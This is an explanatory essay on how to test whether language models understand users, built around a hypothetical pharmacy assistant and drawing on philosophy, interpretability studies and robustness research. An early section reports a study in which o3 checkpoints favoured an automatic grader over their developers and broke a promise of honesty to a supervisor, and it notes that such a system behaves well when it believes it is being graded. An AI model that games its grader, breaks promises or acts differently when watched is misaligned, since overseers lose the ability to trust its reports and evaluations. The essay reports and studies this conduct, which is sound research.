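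On multiple-choice questions of this sort, the largest models scored close to full marks for helpful intentions, and smaller ones did worse. However, a change of response can have a simpler explanation. A model that had learned to give the next relevant piece of first-aid advice would also switch from recommending an ambulance to recommending aspirin.

### Changing a belief to reveal a goal

Researchers can learn more about a system's goal by changing its beliefs. If they teach a system that someone prefers X, and it then starts doing X, it may be trying to please that person. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whom models were trying to please.

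During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. The developers hope that it will learn to do what users and developers want, but it could learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Normally nobody can tell these apart by watching, because the grader is supposed to reward what people want. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

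gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to describe both the grader's preferences and the users'. If they mentioned only the grader's, a helpful model might infer that users shared them and adopt the style for the users' sake, as happened in early trials. Højmark and colleagues kept the preferences out of the prompt because the model might disbelieve them, or recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate a description.

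To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more on average, although the trend was stronger on some sets than others.

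In one of the tests, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents described a grader and a leadership that wanted opposite things. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
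|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the earlier version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the later version's odds by nearly 70. If the later version had been serving OpenAI's leadership, the difference would have gone the other way.

This is better evidence about a goal than a record of past behaviour, because the researchers changed the belief and the behaviour changed accordingly. They can't rule out that some other feature of the documents favoured one party. The result also doesn't show why the model sided with the grader, since it could value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The researchers tested unfinished versions of o3 on tasks like those it trained on. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular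 range of inputs, so the pharmacy can't infer from these figures how often its assistant puts a grader before a customer.

The pharmacy has a reason to be careful about its tests, because a system that serves the grader would behave well whenever it thinks someone is grading it and correctly guesses what they want. The pharmacy should therefore make its test conversations look like ordinary ones and compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

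### From single decisions to conversations

Each of Smolin and Wilder's predictions concerned a single decision, for which the model received all the facts at once, with a clear question and a choice of answers. A pharmacy customer supplies the facts a few at a time, and the assistant has to decide whether to answer her, ask a question or change her order. Using a hidden number to predict which patients a model would screen doesn't show that anyone can predict when the model will ask the customer which tablets she means. Smolin and Wilder leave such tasks to future research.

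The belief may also change from one message to the next for no good reason. A customer who types "Are you sure?" has given no evidence about her tablets, but some models that Pal and colleagues tested gave up confident answers when a user merely told them they were wrong. Ward and colleagues found that a trait such as truthfulness could stay constant over a conversation in some settings, while in others it mirrored the model's earlier behavior in that conversation. An assistant whose truthfulness depends on its earlier replies might be truthful in every test that asks a single question, but much less truthful after one false reply.

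After one wrong prediction, the rest of a conversation can also be harder to predict, because the unexpected reply changes what the customer types next. She might correct the assistant, or she might thank it and go to the checkout.

The pharmacy could test an attribution by adapting the branching experiment. It would make several copies of a saved conversation, including the assistant's reasoning, up to the point where the customer asks about "these". In one copy it would ask which tablets the assistant thinks she means. In the others it would ask for the maximum daily dose, ask whether to take them with food, or accept an offer to replace them. If the assistant names the ibuprofen in the first copy, then in the others it should give the dose for ibuprofen, recommend food, and remove the ibuprofen from the basket. The pharmacy could then repeat the test from a later point, after the customer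 has mentioned that her husband takes paracetamol, to see whether the assistant still thinks she means the ibuprofen.

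## Does it matter how the system produces its answers?

The branching test relies only on what the assistant writes and does. Two assistants could respond identically in every copy of the conversation while using completely different methods. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the method matters when the replies are right. The pharmacy has a practical reason to care, because the method may determine how the assistant handles untested questions.

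### Judging by conversation

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he proposed replacing it with a game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

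*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), reports an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, but only 36% without those instructions. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%.

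The instructions changed GPT-4.5's manner but probably did little to improve its ability to interpret what somebody means. ELIZA, which has no such ability, did about as well as GPT-4o. The results show that people can't reliably recognise a well-instructed model in a short chat, but are weak evidence about whether the model would correctly identify which tablets a customer is asking about.

Turing also described a more searching test, the oral exam used to find out whether a pupil understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner changes a detail each time and checks that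 the answer changes for a good reason, much as the pharmacy does when it swaps the ibuprofen in the basket for paracetamol.

### Right answers without understanding

The philosopher John Searle argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a system could pass any such test without understanding a word. He was responding to a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a badly burnt one and storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't include that detail.

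Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with a story and questions in Chinese, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others. He matches the symbols purely by shape, but the rules are so well written that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he does understand. Nobody outside can tell from his answers that he understands only the English stories. Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding, since he runs the program and understands none of the Chinese.

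The best-known objection is that Searle is only part of a system, and the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. His critics can say that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese. He objects that their only evidence for this second system is its good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. But his own conclusion also depends on a disputable assumption, that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else does either.

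Whether or not Searle's Chinese room argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect mistakes. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so if it answered questions at a pharmacy, every customer would get the right warning. He also applies the argument to all programs, including ELIZA, so it can't help anyone choose a good assistant over a bad one.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine with a much simpler method. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side says only sensible things. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine always responds sensibly, but Block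 thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every line in advance.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to cover too many conversations. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

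An assistant that copes with a wide range of new messages must handle most of them by some more general method than looking up stored replies, because by Block's figures even four sentences can combine in 10^60 ways. Block also mentions a more practical machine, which combines a modest stock of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, and thinks it might do as well in a Turing test as most people would. Such a machine could answer the pharmacy's hundred most common questions perfectly but rely only on tricks for the rest.

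### The pragmatist reply

A pragmatist would say that a difference with no observable effect is not a real difference. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker would have as much claim to know the language as a person, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's procedure of sampling questions and marking the answers reflects a similar attitude.

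Block partly agrees. If we met Martians who traded with us, made films we enjoyed and wrote for our journals, he argues, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because we discovered that their minds worked differently from ours. He insists only that some methods, such as looking up every reply, don't count as intelligence.

The pragmatist's view seems right for deciding whether to rely on a system, since a shortcut that works throughout the scope does customers no harm. The pharmacy's table of drug interactions involves no understanding and may be the most dependable part of the service. But Block takes Dummett's view to cover potential as well as actual behaviour, and the pharmacy can observe only a small sample of what its assistant would do. A pragmatist can therefore care how the assistant produces its answers, because the method is evidence about the answers nobody has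 seen.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that has only seen words has no way to learn their meaning, and that knowing a system learned language this way allows a prediction about its behaviour. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them, and understanding as working out the intention from the words.

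In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here. B can't see A's sticks either, so B's only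 advantage is having handled sticks before.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar plea for help with a bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 blog post, the writer Gwern Branwen got reasonable advice about the bear from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, with some effort. Today's assistants give such advice when simply asked.

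This doesn't refute the argument, because Bender and Koller meant the bear as an illustration. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports Koller's claim that unrestricted communication "will eventually expose" a system that has learned only from words. But no number of successes could refute that claim, since the next message might always expose the system. The pharmacy also can't use the claim to work out which messages to worry about.

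Many current systems also fall outside Bender and Koller's argument, which concerns systems that learn only by predicting text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe models that also process images, and agents that act, observe the results and adapt. Developers also train assistants on people's ratings of their replies, and these ratings carry some information about what users wanted.

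Text alone may teach a system more than the octopus story suggests. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the story is most convincing if causal or informational links to the world are the only way to give a representation its content. Some philosophers think a representation could also get its content by matching the structure of what it represents, as the layout of a street map matches a town even if the mapmaker never went there.

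*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence of such a match. Language models and vision models both turn their inputs into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. A simple linear formula can closely convert one model's lists into the other's, even though one model learned only from text and the other only from images. The paper takes this as strong evidence that text contains enough structure to approximate sensory experience. A sceptic could reply that researchers usually find such a formula from examples that pair words with pictures, which the octopus doesn't have. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a text-only model learns nothing about how things in the world relate to one another.

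### What knowing the method can predict

Block gives an example of how much we can learn from knowing a method. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. He moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Somebody who had watched a hundred of these double matches would have good statistical reason to expect him to do well in the next one, and might expect him to beat an ordinary club player too. But knowing his method would be enough to predict, without watching a single game, that he will do badly against only one opponent, because he will have no moves to copy.

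An assistant could have a similar weakness. Suppose it takes "these" to mean whichever painkiller the customer added to the basket last. This works unless the basket contains two painkillers and the customer means the other one, which happens in 0.2% of messages. The assistant has about a 14% chance of answering 1,000 randomly chosen messages without a mistake (0.998^1000). If it does, the pharmacy can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.3%. That is true until the pharmacy starts selling ibuprofen and paracetamol together at a discount, which raises the share of messages the assistant misreads to 20%. At 20,000 questions a month, the number of misreadings rises from 40 to 4,000. The pharmacy could not have foreseen this from the test results, but a developer who knew the rule could have predicted it when the pharmacy planned the offer.

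Researchers have made predictions like this about real models. Bender and Koller describe work by McCoy and colleagues (2019) on BERT, an early Google language model that scored well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT relied on shortcuts, such as checking whether the two sentences shared words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly infer "the nurse called the patient" from "the patient called the nurse". The researchers wrote a test on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT scored well below chance.

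Researchers inferred BERT's method from its behaviour and its training data. Knowing how developers trained a model rarely settles what method it uses. Keller and Eisenmann criticise the argument that a system trained only to predict the next word must be reciting memorised patterns. They argue that a simple training goal can produce complicated ways of meeting it. Researchers can also look inside a model to find out which method it has learned.

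### Swapping the parts of a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, and small components called attention heads update this list with information from earlier tokens. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal meaning.

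*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) investigates which attention heads a model uses to answer questions about false beliefs, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 heads. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, and the model must say where Alice would go to find it. The right answer is Elm Avenue, which the model could reach by tracking what Alice saw or by using a memorized pattern of how such stories usually end.

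The researchers ran the model on two stories and copied the output of a single head from one run into the other. The skill lies in choosing the stories. For example:

| Story | What happens | Where Alice would go |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, and Alice misses it | Elm Avenue |
| Target | The truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, and Alice watches | Elm Avenue |

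Both answers are the same. If a head carries only the answer, copying its output from the source to the target changes nothing. If it carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date, the model should now treat her as having missed the move in the target story too, and shift towards Juniper Lane. The head's score is

(preference for Juniper Lane over Elm Avenue after the swap) − (the same preference before it),

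where the preference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Sahin and colleagues averaged this score over many pairs of stories for every head. They also used pairs in which Alice misses the move both times but the streets are reversed, which picks out the heads that carry the answer.

The two searches found largely different heads. Those that respond to an out-of-date belief are mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that fetch the answer are mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both the belief's status and the answer changed between the stories, the sum of a head's two separate scores predicted its combined effect almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). Further tests suggested that the earlier heads direct the later ones' attention. When the researchers removed the "out of date" signal, the later heads attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one.

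### Beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues then replaced Alice with two things that can be out of date but have no mind, a photograph and a copied list. In the photograph version, somebody photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, the owner moves it, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. The list version uses short Python programs. In Python, "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, which stays the same when the original changes, while "b = a" only gives the original a second name, so b changes too.

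Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The heads' scores for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their scores for photographs and 0.87 with those for code. To check that the heads were doing the same job, the researchers measured the average difference in the outputs of 22 of them between out-of-date and up-to-date cases in one task. They then added that difference while the model worked on a second task. The table compares the resulting shift in the model's answers with the shift from using the second task's own difference.

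| Difference measured on | Effect on beliefs | Effect on photographs | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

The signal from photographs changed the model's answers about Alice slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. When the researchers shuffled the same differences among the heads, the effect nearly disappeared. So these heads seem to detect whether any stored version, in a mind, a picture or a computer's memory, no longer matches the current facts. But the transfer is far from complete in some directions, which suggests that each task also involves something specific to it.

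In people, brain scans have suggested a more specialised method, with one region responding much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. But the model can use a general method, treating Alice like a camera, and still understand beliefs, just as a pharmacist can understand doses while using the same arithmetic for them as for change. Block's point about the Martians also applies, since a method can differ from ours and still be a good one. The result also counts against the idea that the model merely recognises a famous plot, because a Python program has no plot. A method that works for lists and photographs may well work for stories unlike any in the training data.

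A photograph never changes, but a person can update a belief by looking again, receiving a phone call or guessing. A model that checked only whether Alice saw the move could therefore go wrong when she finds out later. This might explain why the models that de Haan and colleagues tested predicted that Adu would look in the chest for a flower he could see on the suitcase. Nobody has tested this explanation, and those were different models, but it predicts that the "out of date" signal will stay on after Adu walks into the room.

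Sahin and colleagues make the more cautious prediction that the same pattern will appear in other theory-of-mind tasks only when success depends on tracking a difference between two states of affairs. At the pharmacy, this would cover recognizing that a customer doesn't know her husband has changed the basket, but not working out that she wants to be rid of a backache by tonight.

The evidence comes from simple stories built from three templates, each with one change, and from two fairly small models. The second model, Gemma-2-27B, showed the same division of labour between heads, but the researchers ran only some of the analyses on it. They also note that finding no heads reserved for beliefs doesn't prove there are none. A pharmacy that uses a much larger model can't assume that its model works the same way.

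### Reading what a model has inferred about its user

Swapping heads shows what a component does. A probe is a cheaper tool that shows what information is present. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, a typical probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. To build one for the pharmacy, researchers would collect conversations in which they know whether the customer meant the ibuprofen. They would adjust the weights w and the constant b until p was high for those conversations and low for the others, then check it on conversations they had held back.

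In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a version of Llama 2 to read what the chatbot had inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They displayed the results next to the chat. When they altered the model's internal activity to change these inferences, its replies changed accordingly.

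In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues gave models conversations containing stereotyped hints about who the user was. The models inferred the user's group from these hints, and for some groups the inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. Using a probe to push the models' internal activity towards the stated identity reduced the problem. A pharmacy's assistant could likewise take a customer for a teenager and keep giving her explanations meant for one after she says she is a nurse, with nothing in its replies to show why.

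A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. The contents of the basket are in the assistant's input, so a probe could probably detect the ibuprofen in the assistant's internal activity even if the assistant ignored the basket and guessed. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activity that the probe reads, as Chen and colleagues did. If shifting that activity from "ibuprofen" to "paracetamol" changes the answer from a warning to a yes, while equally large random changes don't, the model is probably using the information.

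The probe may also have learned the wrong thing. If customers in the training conversations always meant the last item in the basket, a probe meant to detect what the customer means could instead detect the last item. It would then agree with an assistant that makes the same mistake. Building any probe also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent out their models usually don't provide. The pharmacy would need an open model or a supplier willing to build the probe.

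If the pharmacy can get a probe, it could use it to choose which replies a pharmacist should check. Suppose the assistant misreads 10 in every 1,000 messages, and the pharmacy flags every reply that names a different drug from the one the probe indicates. If this catches 8 of the 10 misreadings and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies, the pharmacist has to check about 58 replies to find 8 errors. The assistant doesn't have to use the information the probe reads for this to work, as long as the disagreements predict errors. But the pharmacy would have measured those rates on familiar kinds of message, and an unusual message could cause errors in both the probe and the assistant.

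## Why does apparent understanding fail on unusual inputs?

A test result applies only to the kinds of messages tested, in the proportions tested. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers 1,000 randomly chosen messages without a mistake. The pharmacy can then say with 95% confidence that the assistant misreads at most 0.3% of such messages. But if one group of customers sends 1% of the messages, the assistant could still misread 30% of theirs, because 30% of 1% is 0.3%. If the pharmacy receives 20,000 messages a month, that group sends 200 of them, and the assistant could misread 60.

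In general, if the overall failure rate is at most r and a group sends a share s of the messages, the group's failure rate can be as high as r / s. Checking the group's own messages in the sample hardly helps, because there are only about ten of them, and ten faultless answers can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. The pharmacy would need 1,000 messages from the group to lower the ceiling on the group's failure rate to 0.3%. A random sample would have to contain about 100,000 messages to include that many, so collecting the group's messages directly takes less work.

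Distribution shift makes this worse. If messages of kind i have a failure rate rᵢ and make up a share sᵢ of the test and tᵢ of the messages in use, then

tested failure rate = Σ sᵢ × rᵢ, and failure rate in use = Σ tᵢ × rᵢ.

The failure rate in use can therefore be up to the largest tᵢ / sᵢ times the tested rate. If the 1% group grows to 5% of messages, the pharmacy's ceiling rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. If a kind of message never occurred in the test, its sᵢ is zero and there is no ceiling. A sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of missing a kind that makes up one message in 1,000.

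These worst cases matter mainly because failures are not spread evenly. Researchers have found several kinds of input on which language models fail far more often than usual.

### Familiar questions with one detail changed

A customer writes, "My doctor stopped my heart tablets in March. Can I take ibuprofen?" Most messages that mention heart tablets and ibuprofen call for a warning about combining them. The assistant may give that warning here too, even though the customer no longer takes the heart tablets.

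Memorization is a likely cause. If a model's training text repeats a question many times, nearly always with the same answer, the model learns to produce that answer in response to that wording. Changing one word leaves most of the wording in place, so the model may still give the old answer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) with 30 riddles from the internet and an altered version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

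| | Right on genuine riddles | Right on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always answered as if it contained a trick. To measure memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version.

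People mostly gave the plain answer to these cowboy questions, even though they read the same words as the model, including the closing "How is this possible?", which might reasonably suggest a trick.

The problem has shrunk in some newer models. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best were nearly perfect on 25 classic puzzles but did much worse than people on 149 altered versions. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. Fascendini and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without reasoning before the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right across both kinds of riddle, while every other model answered more than a third of the altered riddles as if they contained a trick.

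Most of the models in *Humanity's First Exam* are newer still, and they reasoned before answering. By Kelly and colleagues' count, less than 1% of the models' answers solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, though only some of the questions had a familiar version.

### Questions that assume something false

Some questions rest on a false assumption. In an example from *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), someone asks what to expect for their 70-year-old mother, who has advanced lymphoma. Her companions have told her that she won't get treatment at this stage. A language model replied sympathetically about palliative care but didn't mention that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. The family might therefore have given up on a treatment that could have saved her.

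The failure is hard to notice because the reply fits the question as written. To answer "What should we expect?", a model has to start from the situation the question describes, and correcting that description means departing from what the user requested. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, suggest that models may also treat agreement as what the user wants.

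None of the models Zhu and colleagues tested corrected more than 30% of the false assumptions in 585 cancer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected 27% and GPT-4o only 6%. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers kept questions because a model had failed them, so the figures exaggerate how often models miss false assumptions in ordinary use. But the results do show that medical knowledge isn't enough for a model to correct these assumptions. GPT-4 Turbo corrected only 15% of them, even though cancer doctors rated its answers to 25 real patients' questions above those of the other models and of medical social workers.

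Sathyanathan and colleagues used a much broader set of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and tested models available in December 2025. They put each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting it. With reasoning turned on, the models contradicted between 58% (GPT-OSS 20B) and 74% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the false claims, which was 2 to 13 percentage points more than with little or no reasoning.

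When told to write an article supporting a false claim, the reasoning models failed to challenge 37–70% of the claims. Some of these failures may not be misunderstandings, because a person who demands a persuasive article may know that it will be one-sided. Replies that invented evidence are harder to excuse, and they made up about 12% of 240 failures that the researchers read.

Making a model question claims more often can also lead it to reject true ones. Reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's score on false claims from 55% to 67% but lowered its score on true ones from 77% to 70%. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found the same pattern across many models and tests. Methods that caught more false assumptions tended to do worse on ordinary questions, because their fact-checking also rejected true assumptions.

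Suppose that 5% of the pharmacy's questions rest on a false assumption. A new instruction makes the assistant correct 90% of these assumptions instead of 60%, but also makes it dispute 5% of true ones. In 1,000 questions, it corrects 15 more mistaken customers and wrongly contradicts about 48 others. That may be worthwhile for questions about combining medicines but not for questions about delivery times. Many tests consist mostly of false assumptions, so they would show only the improvement.

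### Users who believe something false

Suppose a customer tells the assistant, "I think the apixaban is for my blood pressure." Later the pharmacist asks the assistant what this customer thinks her tablets are for. If it replies that they prevent clots, it has reported what apixaban does instead of what the customer believes. The pharmacist then won't realize that she might stop taking them once her blood pressure is normal.

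Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs. In one task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. The figures below come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary of their article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

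| | Models older than GPT-4o | GPT-4o (May 2024) and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| How much less likely a model was to acknowledge the user's belief if it was false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Loss of accuracy when another person's belief was false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were much better at recognising falsehoods and at reporting what a third person, "Mary", believes, but hardly better at acknowledging the user's own mistaken belief. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...* lists o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 among them, so the newest date from early 2025.

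The problem persisted in an August 2026 retest, which also helps explain it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families with 18 ways of stating a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but it reversed with "I seriously doubt", and the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

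The models could usually report what the user believed, but they often checked whether the claim was true instead. When their written reasoning included this check, they answered correctly for 25% of false claims, compared with 76% when it didn't. For "believe" and similar verbs, an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, and an instruction to check them lowered it to 37%.

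Some of these errors may come from a reasonable reading of a strange question. Someone who says "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" already knows the answer, so a listener might suppose they mean "Am I right?" Nobody would read "Does Mary believe that X?" that way, which could explain why the newer models had so little trouble with it. If so, the pharmacy could avoid many of these errors by telling the assistant to record what the customer thinks, even if the customer is wrong. That instruction should cover only the pharmacist's notes, since the customer still needs to hear what apixaban is for. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models from the leading companies, so their results don't show whether those models make the same mistake.

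### Typing errors, tone and dialect

A misspelled message contains different tokens from a correctly spelled one, even if a person would barely notice the difference. Medical training data is also usually much tidier than what patients write, as Abinitha Gourabathina points out in the MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) measured how medical advice changed when they altered the writing of 208 patient cases in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They recorded whether GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med advised each patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have something like a lab test. A model's advice can change between runs of the same message, so they subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original.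 The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Extra changes of advice | Extra patients wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language ("maybe", "sort of") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Dramatic language did more harm than typing errors. MIT News reports 7–9% more advice to manage at home, but the paper gives roughly that figure for changes in advice in either direction. Overall accuracy on these cases hardly changed, so a pharmacy that looked only at the average would have missed the patients the models wrongly told to stay at home. With extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

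All four models are old, so these figures don't show whether fearful wording or bad spelling still changes the advice current models give.

Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English, which is a crude approximation. Someone writing in a second language may spell every word correctly but choose the wrong one. Dialect causes a different problem, because a familiar word can have another meaning. A customer in Glasgow who wants her tablets "with my messages" wants them with her shopping. The training data for large models probably includes that expression, but it contains far less text in most dialects and smaller languages than in standard English, so models have had fewer chances to learn such meanings. Dialect can also affect a reply when the model understands every word. Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier research in which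 language models associated African American English with stereotypes. The pharmacy can't estimate its failure rate for these customers by adding errors to standard English, so it should test the system on real messages from them.

### People fail on trick questions too

People also fall for trick questions. In the riddle study they got 66% right overall, about the same as the models' 68%, but they failed on different items. People tended to miss the trick in a genuine riddle, while models tended to find a trick where there was none. This difference weakens the argument that a model's failures are poor evidence about whether it understands because people fail too.

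Memory may explain much of this difference. Hardly anyone in the study reported already knowing a riddle, and the researchers excluded the few answers from people who did. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer that Friday is the horse. Teaching people the original riddles before giving them the altered ones would be a fairer comparison.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also found that people and models have different weaknesses. It compared how 36 medical students and three models, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, responded to 800 versions of medical cases. Changes to the patient's gender or tone affected the models more than the students. But when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation or a summary, the students recommended more care at home and fewer tests, while the models' advice didn't shift in this way. The students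 also agreed with one another less than the models did. It would therefore be wrong to treat the students as a stable standard.

Kelly and colleagues found that people tended to do worst on the types of questions where models did best (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects in pictures, where the models did poorly. The people and the models answered partly different sets of questions, so only the ranking of the types is comparable.

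These differences make human review more useful. Suppose the assistant misreads 1% of messages. If a pharmacist who reviews its replies overlooks 5% of those misreadings, 0.05% of all messages are misread without being caught. If the pharmacist found the same messages confusing and overlooked half of the misreadings, the figure would be 0.5%. But the differences also make the assistant's mistakes harder to foresee. A pharmacist who invents test cases will tend to think of messages that would confuse a person, and may never think of adding "My doctor stopped my heart tablets in March."

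### Checks that can give warning

The pharmacy could compare each new message with the ones it has tested. Ordinary software can detect a language or a drug name that never occurred in the tests and send the message to a pharmacist. This should catch a message in Polish or a question about a newly approved medicine. It would probably miss an altered version of a familiar question, which is difficult because it looks so much like an ordinary one.

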